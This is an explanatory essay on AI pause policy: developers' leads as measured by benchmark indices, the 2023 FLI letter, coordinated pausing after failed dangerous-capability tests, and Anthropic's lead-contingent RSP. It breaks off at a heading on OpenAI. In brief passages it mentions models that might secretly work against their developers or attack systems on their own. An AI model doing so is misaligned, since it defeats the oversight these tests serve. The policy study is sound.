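# When and for how long a leading AI developer should pause

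## What a lead is, and what a developer can pause

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems and compete to stay ahead of each other. Some researchers have proposed that the leading company should at some point pause part of its work and use the time to make its systems safer before the others catch up. They worry that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone is learning to align the systems, that is, to make them reliably pursue what their developers intend. Because the companies are competing, none of them has an obvious time to let alignment research catch up.

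The proposals differ on whether a developer should pause before a large training run, before a public release, or when AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. They differ even more on how long the pause should last, from a few months to one or two years to no fixed end. The length could depend on how much time the developer has before a rival passes it, on what rivals or governments would agree to, or on how long the safety work takes, and these can lead to very different lengths.

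### Why the leader

A developer's lead is the time, in calendar months, that its closest rival would need to reach the developer's current capability. If company A has a system in October that company B will match in April, A's lead is six months. A could stop improving its systems for those six months and nobody would pass it. A developer spends its lead when it uses that time for safety work instead of further capability. Some writers call this "burning" the lead, and the lead may belong to a country. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the phrase "burn the full lead of the US on safety".

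If B, a follower, pauses, A carries on, and the world's most capable system arrives when it would have anyway. B's pause may make its own products safer, but only A's pause postpones the first dangerous system, and only for as long as A's lead lasts. A also encounters new hazards first, so its researchers can study problems that the others will face some months later.

A can use each month of its lead only once. If it pauses for its full lead, it ends up level with its rival and has no lead left to use if a worse problem turns up the next year. So when A pauses matters as much as how long it pauses.

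### What can stop, and when

A pause is a deliberate stop to a stated activity. The activity needs to be stated because a company can halt one stage of development while the others continue. The developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, which ties up a great deal of computing power. Reinforcement learning (RL), training by reward for successful behaviour, then makes the model better at long practical tasks. In internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model, often before anyone else does, partly to write code and run experiments for the next model. "Deployment" on its own means making the model available to users outside the company.

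| Activity that stops | What the stop holds back | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| A new training run | A more capable base model | RL on existing models, their use and sale |
| Further RL | More skilful agents built on the same base | Research, use and sale of existing models |
| Internal use | AI help with the next model; accidents inside the company | Research by people, tests in isolation |
| Public release | Misuse by outsiders; copying by rivals | All internal work, including the next training run |

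The rows differ in how much lead the company loses. A company that only holds back a release keeps improving its systems, so it loses revenue and customers but little or no technical lead. A company that stops all training loses lead at the full rate.

A pause's trigger is the event or measurement that starts it. If the trigger comes before training, nobody can test the model because it does not exist yet. If it comes before deployment, the developer has a finished model and test results, and may already have been using the model internally for some time. AI research automation, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, does not happen at a fixed point in any one model's life. It develops through internal use over several generations of models, as people do less and less of the research themselves. An early trigger is less likely to come too late, but a later one lets the developer spend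 the pause working on systems closer to the dangerous kind, with more capable AI to help.

A pause also needs a resume condition, which can be a set date or a result such as passing a test. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but it will arrive whether or not the safety work has succeeded. If the pause ends only when a result is achieved, the work may take longer than the lead lasts. The developer must then either resume without meeting the condition or let a rival overtake it.

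A company that paces itself, rather than pausing, keeps making progress but more slowly than it could, for instance by allowing more time for tests between one model and the next. Its safety researchers then see a series of slightly more capable models, whereas during a full pause they would have the same model throughout. But outsiders can check a pause more easily, because they only need to know whether a training run is going. To check that a company is moving at half speed, they would need to know its full speed, which nobody observes.

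### The arithmetic of spending a lead

The leads and speeds that follow are invented, for illustration. Suppose that a leader and its closest rival normally make progress at the same rate, and call that rate 1. The leader is six months ahead. If it stops completely, it loses one month of lead for every month that passes, and the rival draws level after six. At half speed it loses half a month per month, so the lead lasts twelve. In general:

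months until the rival draws level = lead ÷ (rival's speed − leader's speed)

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Months that a six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| ½ | 1 | 12 |
| 0 | ¾ | 8 |
| ½ | ¾ | 24 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| ½ | 2 | 4 |

If the leader moves all the freed staff and computers to safety work, stopping development for six months and running it at half speed for twelve allow the same amount of that work, equal to six months of the whole company's effort. Running at half speed spreads the effort over a longer time, which helps if each experiment depends on the results of the last, but helps much less if the shortage is of people or computing power.

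A rival may well slow down when the leader does, although the simple sum assumes that it keeps its pace. Followers read what the leader publishes, hire its staff, and train their own models on the outputs of its models, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes distillation and talent among the possible means by which Chinese and open-model companies could compete with the frontier. If the leader stops producing things to copy, rivals that rely on copying slow down too. In the table, a rival that drops to three-quarters speed needs eight months to catch a stopped leader, and two years to catch one moving at half speed. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a rival's pace comes from copying, which greatly affects how much pacing can achieve.

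A lead can also be overestimated. Suppose a leader seems six months ahead based on past progress. A rival whose own AI systems speed up its research may move at twice its old rate, and would then catch up in three months if the leader stopped, or four if the leader continued at half its old speed. By the definition of a lead, this leader was only three months ahead. Any lead estimated from past progress will be too long if research is accelerating. This is a particular problem for plans to stop when AI research is automated, since a rival a few months behind may be automating its own research by then.

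### How large present leads are

The best public evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one number per model. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The scale is linear, so in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

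OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top of the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI found that 17 models held the top place in turn between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at 98 days.

The seven-week figure measures how long a model leads, but a company decides whether to pause, and it can stay ahead by replacing its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 overtook it, so the company led for 194 days without a break. Globaia, which charts the same data by company, counts 12 changes of leader between labs since GPT-4, or roughly three months per lead, including GPT-4's long one. Epoch AI counts any model with a higher estimated score as a new leader, and some leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

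Another way to estimate a lead is to convert the gap in scores into time. In September 2026, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a two-point lead is worth about seven weeks. A developer with that lead could stop completely for about seven weeks, or work at half speed for about fourteen, before losing it. The lead was smaller earlier in the year, when Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, as ProPakistani reported. At the same rate, that one-point gap is worth about three and a half weeks.

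The conversion from points to months is rough. A table from Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a confidence interval from about 156 to 167, which spans nine months of progress. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because their scores come from many of the same tests and share some errors. Even so, a two-point gap is weak evidence of any lead. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch AI refits the index to new data. And if the frontier were moving at 30 points a year rather than 15, two points would equal less than four weeks of progress.

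Who leads also depends on the field. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but in the same September comparison it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Software engineering probably matters more for automating AI research, and Anthropic had the lead there that could give it time to pause.

The order has since changed again. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly kept first place on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A company planning to use up its lead over several months would need to be confident that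 it would still have one, and the record of 2026 gives little reason for that confidence.

Leads over more distant rivals are longer. Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models, whose core parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. This figure treats an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. That better fits the average gap of 8 points, which is a little over six months of progress at 15 points a year. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. Both lag estimates may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on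 public ones. Epoch AI has since reported longer lags in particular skills. It reported a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Based on that average, the leading American companies could pause for about seven months before a Chinese developer caught up if they agreed to stop together, while any one of them acting alone might have weeks. Greenblatt (2025) arranges the plans in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* by how much political will there is and how much lead time that leaves for safety work. Even the plans with a pause of only a few months are based on a longer lead than the September gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 implies.

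All these figures rest on models that outsiders can test, and a company's best system may not be among them. Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use but gave only a restricted group access to Claude Mythos 5, which it said had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5. Restricted access does not always conceal a more capable system, however. Hindustan Times reported that the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Outsiders know even less about models that a company has trained but not announced.

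The true lead may thus be several months when the index shows seven weeks, or there may be no lead if the rival has an unreleased model of its own. The leader can measure how far its internal systems are ahead of its public ones, but it has to guess that gap for its rivals.

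## Stopping before training: the six-month letter of 2023

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted companies to stop before the next, larger training run, whatever tests of existing models might show, so the letter is the clearest case of a trigger that comes before training.

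### What the signatories asked for

The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies could still sell GPT-4, do research on it and train smaller systems. Nobody can know before training exactly how powerful a model will be, so the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, suggested that the pause could apply to any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. The Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) says governments can monitor computation more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips for months and the supply chain for those chips is highly centralised.

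The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They did not give the companies a deadline or specify which governments should act.

Although the letter addressed every lab, the pause would have restricted very few of them. *Policymaking in the Pause* includes an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch that GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation to train as the next largest model. Most companies could have complied without changing their plans, and a rival could have spent the six months training a model up to GPT-4's level. The pause would mostly have affected OpenAI, by reducing its lead.

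The Future of Life Institute also proposed how to use the pause. The labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit them, and any system that followed them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would work on making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and better aligned. At the same time, developers would help governments set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, certify systems, assign liability for harm and fund safety research.

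### Why six months, and what would end the pause

The Future of Life Institute chose the length of the pause to preserve the lead over other countries. A six-month pause "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", it wrote in its FAQ. Olsson (2023), in *Why the Swedes are losing the AI debate*, gave the same reason second-hand, writing that nobody should have to fear that China would get a head start. The Institute did not base the length on the time that safety work would need. It admitted in the FAQ that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped only that a pause would help to gather the political will for them.

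The Institute seems to have been right about the lead. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for almost a year, and rivals first released a better model a little over eleven months after the letter, so a six-month pause would have used up about half of OpenAI's lead. This estimate counts only models that outsiders could test, and a rival may have had an equal model in-house some months earlier. A company that paused alone for six months in September 2026, when the leader was about seven weeks ahead on the same index, would have lost first place well before the pause ended.

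The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no condition for ending it. In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute described the request as a pause "for 6 months", without the letter's "at least". In *Policymaking in the Pause*, published on 12 April, the Institute wrote that it had called on labs to pause until they had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A company that paused in March 2023 could have resumed that September under the FAQ's wording but might still be paused under the April paper's wording.

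The standard of proof was unclear too. The Institute supported "beyond a reasonable doubt" by citing a principle of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That principle is weaker, since it allows a known risk that regulators consider reasonable. By September 2023 Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, was comparing AI to medicines. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said that companies that took longer to show their systems were safe would have to wait longer. Some critics had wanted more than six months from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in TIME that the moratorium was better than nothing but the signatories were asking for too little.

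### The case for stopping before the model exists

Holden Karnofsky explained in *We're Not Ready* (2023) why a developer might be too late if it trained a model, tested it and paused only if the tests went badly. Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

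Karnofsky thought that a model only modestly larger in scale than the best models of 2023 might be able to cause a catastrophe. Testing the finished model would not rule this out, because developers keep finding ways to make models more capable after training, such as fine-tuning them (training them further on selected examples), connecting them to tools, or prompting them to reason step by step. A model may therefore pass every test when it is new and become dangerous a year later without another expensive training run.

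While the developer has sole control of the model, it can respond by adding safeguards or switching the model off. It can't do either to a stolen copy of the weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and apply each new enhancement as it appears. On this argument, the risk begins when the weights exist, even if the company never releases the model. Karnofsky therefore concluded that training models even slightly bigger than the best of 2023 added to the risk.

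Whether this is a reason to stop before training depends on how well companies can guard their weights. A company that could be sure of keeping them could train the model, study it in isolation and then decide what to do next. Karnofsky thought that companies were far from secure enough and that getting there could take years. The argument also applies to existing models, since a thief could enhance GPT-4 too. Drawing the line just above GPT-4 therefore relied on a judgement that GPT-4 was still safe enough and its successor might not be.

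Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained at an MIT event that April that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He said it left out other things OpenAI was doing "on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*). His criticism fits Karnofsky's argument well. If enhancements can make an existing model dangerous, a company can pause all its large training runs and still increase the danger.

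Stopping this early holds back alignment research if, as some people expect, that research goes better with more advanced systems. Karnofsky answered that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023.

Karnofsky would have chosen a much broader pause than the Institute's. It would have been global and backed by regulation, and would have covered general improvements to AI capabilities by any method, the production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and new algorithms that could contribute to those improvements. Developers would have resumed once it was clear how they could go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would have stopped again before the risk rose above that level. Karnofsky thought that the right length for such a series of pauses and small steps could be decades or more. He based this on how long the protective work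 would take, whereas the Institute had based the length of its pause on how long rivals would need to catch up.

### A pause that binds only some developers

Karnofsky did not campaign for his preferred pause, partly because he feared it would produce a weaker one. Only some countries might pause, and researchers would move to the others. Governments might stop large training runs but leave chips, algorithms and post-training work alone. Or they might write rules with so many loopholes that obeying them was more or less voluntary, in which case the people most worried about the risks would leave AI development and the less worried would race ahead.

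Karnofsky gave two examples of partial pauses and judged each, with little confidence in either judgement. In the first, the US Congress bans training runs above the scale of the best current models, with broad public support and the implicit aim of keeping the ban until scientists can put convincing limits on the risks. He thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home, no enforcement abroad and no limits on chips or algorithms, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. In the second, a president pauses scaling through patchily enforced executive orders that the next administration will probably overturn, which Karnofsky thought would be bad.

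Both pauses leave gaps, and chips and algorithms keep improving under both. They differ mainly in how long people expect them to last and how much support they have. If Karnofsky was right, a partial pause does not need to bind everyone at first, as long as it is likely to hold until others join. The Institute's request was weak on this point because it relied on companies to volunteer and its stated minimum was only six months.

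### Whether a pause builds up an overhang

While companies are barred from training larger models, chip makers keep making faster chips and researchers keep finding better methods. This stock of unused computing power and methods is called an overhang. When the pause ends, a developer can use all of it at once and make a sudden jump. Karnofsky worried that banning only large training runs might lead to extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race than if nobody had paused.

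The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the largest training run a company can afford grows fourfold each year, and that it keeps growing at that rate during a pause. Then:

size of the first run after the pause ÷ size of the last run before it = 4^(length of the pause in years)

After a six-month pause, the first new run would be twice as large as the last one. After two years it would be 16 times as large, and after five years about a thousand times. Better algorithms and any money the companies had saved for that run would add to the jump. Without a pause, the companies would have reached the same sizes in smaller steps, and safety researchers could have studied the models along the way. So the overhang is a serious objection to a long ban on training runs but a fairly weak one to a six-month ban.

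A pause could also cover chips and algorithms, as Karnofsky's would. Fewer advances would then accumulate during the pause, but a pause this broad is much harder to get. One commenter on his post argued that a pause of more than ten years that included hardware would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia, and that the public would not accept the job losses. Another replied that the damage would depend on the details, since regulators would need new chips that could monitor their own use, and the existing companies could sell those.

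Regulators could also lift the ban in small stages, which would prevent the jump if they stayed in control until the end. But a war or a change of government could end the ban in a day, and the longer it had lasted, the larger the jump would be.

Even a gradual recovery could do harm. A comment on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a warning that progress after a temporary slowdown may partly catch up with its old trend. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the last and most dangerous stretch before it would be shorter. The commenter did not accept this as a case against people who wanted to slow down, and called the post's target a straw man because those people were not asking for a temporary pause as an end in itself. One person the commenter quoted thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up rules that would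 reduce the risk afterwards. This reply is fair to those people, but it helps the letter less, because the Institute did ask for a temporary pause and, by its own account, the rules would not have been ready when the six months were up.

### Whether an early pause spends credibility

If the companies had stopped for six months in 2023, found nothing alarming and started again, governments and the public might have been harder to persuade when a more dangerous model was close. Karnofsky listed this among the ways a partial pause could end badly, because people might decide that its advocates had "cried wolf" and drop the restrictions. He put his own effort into responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to pause under stated conditions. He expected these to win wider support than an immediate pause, because people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still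 agree on the conditions.

Tegmark believed that asking early would make people more willing to slow down. He told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal was to let people discuss slowing down without fear of looking like Luddites. Musk had not expected a pause either (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*), and he signed to put his view on record.

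The discussion grew after the letter. The Future of Life Institute noted in a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), that by September 2023 the US Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks from AI and the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law. Some of this would probably have happened without the letter, since GPT-4 alarmed people by itself. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, complained in the same press release that there had been a lot of talk and no new laws.

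The letter also did not use up people's willingness to sign. The Institute's statement of September 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support, has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the letter. But signing takes very little effort, and the objection is about an actual pause that requires real sacrifice and later looks unnecessary. The 2023 letter is not a test of that objection, because nobody paused.

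### What the companies did

Albergotti reported that, six months after the letter, companies and consumers were adopting AI even faster. Tegmark said that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race. He told the Guardian, as quoted by DailyAI, that "no company can pause alone". The Institute had expected this problem and argued in its FAQ that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve the pressure on each of them. But it had no way to get that commitment, and governments did not impose the moratorium that was supposed to follow if the companies refused.

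In May 2023 Altman, who had not signed the Institute's letter, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not ask signatories to stop anything. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) noted that many other leading figures who had not signed the Institute's letter also signed the statement.

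Even full compliance might have changed little in those six months. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". OpenAI had made no commitment and outsiders could not check his claim, so this was not a pause in the Institute's sense. Still, a ban on starting a training run delays a company only if it would otherwise have started one. No public model overtook GPT-4 on the Epoch index until five months after the six-month period ended, although we cannot tell from release dates when developers began training the later models. A short pause can fall almost entirely within the normal gap between two generations of models, in which case it barely sets the leader back and adds little time for safety work.

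Developers have since trained models far more capable than GPT-4, the limit set in the letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stronger than GPT-4, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Epoch index, a gap equal to more than two years of progress at the recent rate. Thieves also no longer need to steal a model of GPT-4's level, because anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scores well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies.

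## Stopping after a failed safety test, before deployment

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a model's size to determine whether developers paused. Six months later, Alaga and Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed using test results instead. Their paper, *Coordinated pausing*, asked developers to test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping someone develop a biological weapon, and to pause each time a model failed.

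Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Experts could agree to this without agreeing on what "sufficiently" means, and Alaga and Schuett leave others to define the threshold. They want it to be very high, because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models would fail to trigger one.

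### How a coordinated pause would work

The scheme has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside auditor tests a model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause their work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume when they reach a safety threshold.

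When a model fails a safety test, the developer halts all training of it, including fine-tuning, and does not start or continue training similar models. It does not deploy any of these models, and it restricts access to similar ones that customers already use. It also stops publishing related research, so that others cannot quickly build the same thing. Participating developers would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

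Step 4 partly conflicts with step 2, because the usual ways of making a model safer are forms of training. Alaga and Schuett accepted that some safety techniques also make models more capable. They suggested limiting the data and computing power used for safety work during a pause, and setting a maximum acceptable gain in capability.

The third step limits what the leader can lose by pausing. Suppose company A's model fails in January and company B is six months behind. If B's weaker model does not count as similar, B can keep working until July, when its model reaches A's level and fails the same test. A has then lost its lead, but B cannot pass it while the pause lasts. If A had paused alone, B would have overtaken it in July. This protection depends on B running the tests honestly and pausing if its model fails, and on a workable definition of "similar", which Alaga and Schuett also left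 open.

Companies might also abuse the scheme. The leading company could fake a failed test to hold back its rivals, and a company that had fallen behind could try to trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hoped that transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers would make this difficult.

### Why the pause has no fixed length

Alaga and Schuett proposed that the pause last until the developer understands the dangerous capability and has adequate safeguards, rather than for a set number of weeks or months. They suggested a higher standard for resuming than for stopping, so that a model that had failed would have to pass harder and more varied tests. Otherwise, a developer could train the model to pass the test it had just failed and then resume.

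In an invented example, a developer builds 20 isolated copies of ordinary company networks and decides that a model fails if it breaks into more than two of them without human help. Its new model breaks into nine. The developer stops training, tightens the model's isolation and tells an auditor, who alerts the other developers. The developer's researchers find that the skill came mostly from reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

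The developer could try to show that the model no longer has the skill. The model would have to fail to break into networks that were not used in its retraining, even after testers gave it better tools and tried to restore the skill with further training. But removing the skill might also make the model a worse programmer. The developer could instead leave the skill in place and show that it will not lead to harm. This would require evidence that outsiders cannot get around the safeguards, that thieves cannot take the weights, and that the model does not attack other systems on its own while doing ordinary work.

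How long this takes depends on the standard of proof. If every attempt to get around the safeguards has the same small chance of success, testers can be 95% confident that the chance is below a given limit after about this many failed attempts:

failed attempts needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable chance of success

To show that fewer than one attempt in 100 succeeds, testers need about 300 attempts without a success. For one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. Real attackers learn from each other and change their methods, so even 3,000 failed attempts would not prove that the safeguards will hold.

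When an attempt succeeds, the developer has to make repairs and test again. Suppose that each round of repairs and tests takes three weeks and has a one-in-three chance of ending the pause. The average pause is then nine weeks, but there is a 44% chance that it lasts longer than six weeks and a 13% chance that it exceeds 15. A company that paused alone with the seven-week lead of September 2026 would have a 44% chance of still being paused when its rival caught up.

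Actual assessments can take longer than these rounds. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors examine its models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. This is a pilot, and OpenAI is not pausing while it runs. But if a company had to wait for an assessment like this before resuming, the wait alone would be more than twice as long as the September lead.

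Alaga and Schuett thought that people worried too much about China catching up, partly because they expected American developers' pauses to be too short for that. Their own condition for resuming does not support this expectation. They also admitted that some dangerous models might need a "paradigm shift" rather than a pause, and nobody can plan when one will happen. Another reason they gave was that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared their government's reaction. That has not held up well, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months.

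### Who would enforce it

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ in who can make a developer stop and who can let it start again.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, by contract | The developers together |
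| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

"Coordinated Pausing" rates a voluntary commitment to pause as the weakest option. A contract is stronger, but a developer could break it, pay the penalty and keep going. The paper considers an auditor shared by the developers the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, and it says governments should eventually make pausing a legal duty.

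An agreement between competitors to pause may break antitrust law, because it looks much like a cartel, in which companies jointly hold back their products. European Union law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the Sherman Act in the United States prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. American courts may not accept the defence that an agreement serves the public. Alaga and Schuett, who said that they were not antitrust experts, suggested that each developer could make its own commitment without discussing it with the others. A mutual auditor could also tell the other developers about a failed test, so that competitors would not need to talk to each other. They added that governments have exempted other industries from antitrust rules on matters of public importance.

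The auditor looks like the better of these two ways around the law. If the companies make separate commitments and never discuss them, none can be sure that the others will stop, which is the problem coordination is supposed to solve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it had halted work on its most capable models, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI proposed common standards under which every company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a set capability level, but it left open who would enforce them.

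Parts of the auditor version now exist. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the other assessors as METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR grew out of ARC Evals, which in 2023 was the only organisation Alaga and Schuett thought could act as mutual auditor. The assessors will see unreleased models, source code and training data, and will publish reports. But OpenAI still decides for itself whether to stop, and a bad result there does not oblige any other company to pause. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

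### Anthropic's condition of a significant lead

Many people understood Anthropic to have promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level needed. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the old commitment as covering both development and deployment.

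Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with a narrower promise. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained". It will delay development and deployment as needed to get that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

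The pause therefore ends at the earlier of two moments:

length of the pause = the shorter of (time needed to make the safety argument, time until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead)

Anthropic did not say how many months make a lead significant, and the seven-week gap of September 2026 might not count. It also made a pause harder to start than to end. Before pausing, it needs clear evidence about its rivals, even though they may have unannounced models. It can resume as soon as it stops believing it has a lead.

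Version 3.0 also defines "highly capable" specifically, as describing a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The model in the cyber example might be far less capable than that. None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.0 is specifically about cyberattacks, so Anthropic could find that a model had very dangerous hacking abilities without triggering this promise.

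Anthropic also promised that if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, it will match their precautions and delay until it has done so. Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners and would lose the most by pausing alone.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the overall risk depends on all developers. If a careful company paused and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

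In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the change. He had promoted such policies in 2023 as an alternative to an immediate pause, and later joined Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing even if other developers did not, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

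Some readers thought the impression had been correct. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier account of such commitments, in which developers would delay "if needed" until the safeguards were in place. The commenter admitted that this did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to read it as including the exception "unless others are not delaying". A promise that a company can withdraw when competition gets harder is of little use to competitors deciding whether to stop as well.

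Anthropic's argument is stronger for training than for release, because holding back a release uses up little or no technical lead. Anthropic could have promised to withhold any model that failed its tests, whatever the size of its lead, but it made delays to both training and release depend on the lead. The lost revenue from withholding a model would still matter, since revenue pays for computing power, but this is a weaker reason than the one Anthropic gave.

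Later versions give Anthropic more room to pause but add no duty to do so. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the promises do not cover. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Under version 3.0, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, had to approve the report if Anthropic's case for continuing relied heavily on the risks that rivals were creating anyway.

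A condition based on the developer's lead could be much easier to check. In September 2026 thezvi suggested that Anthropic release no new model of its two largest kinds until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next major upgrade or someone plausibly caught up with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had released the upgrade, but not what Anthropic believes about its lead.

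### OpenAI's thresholds

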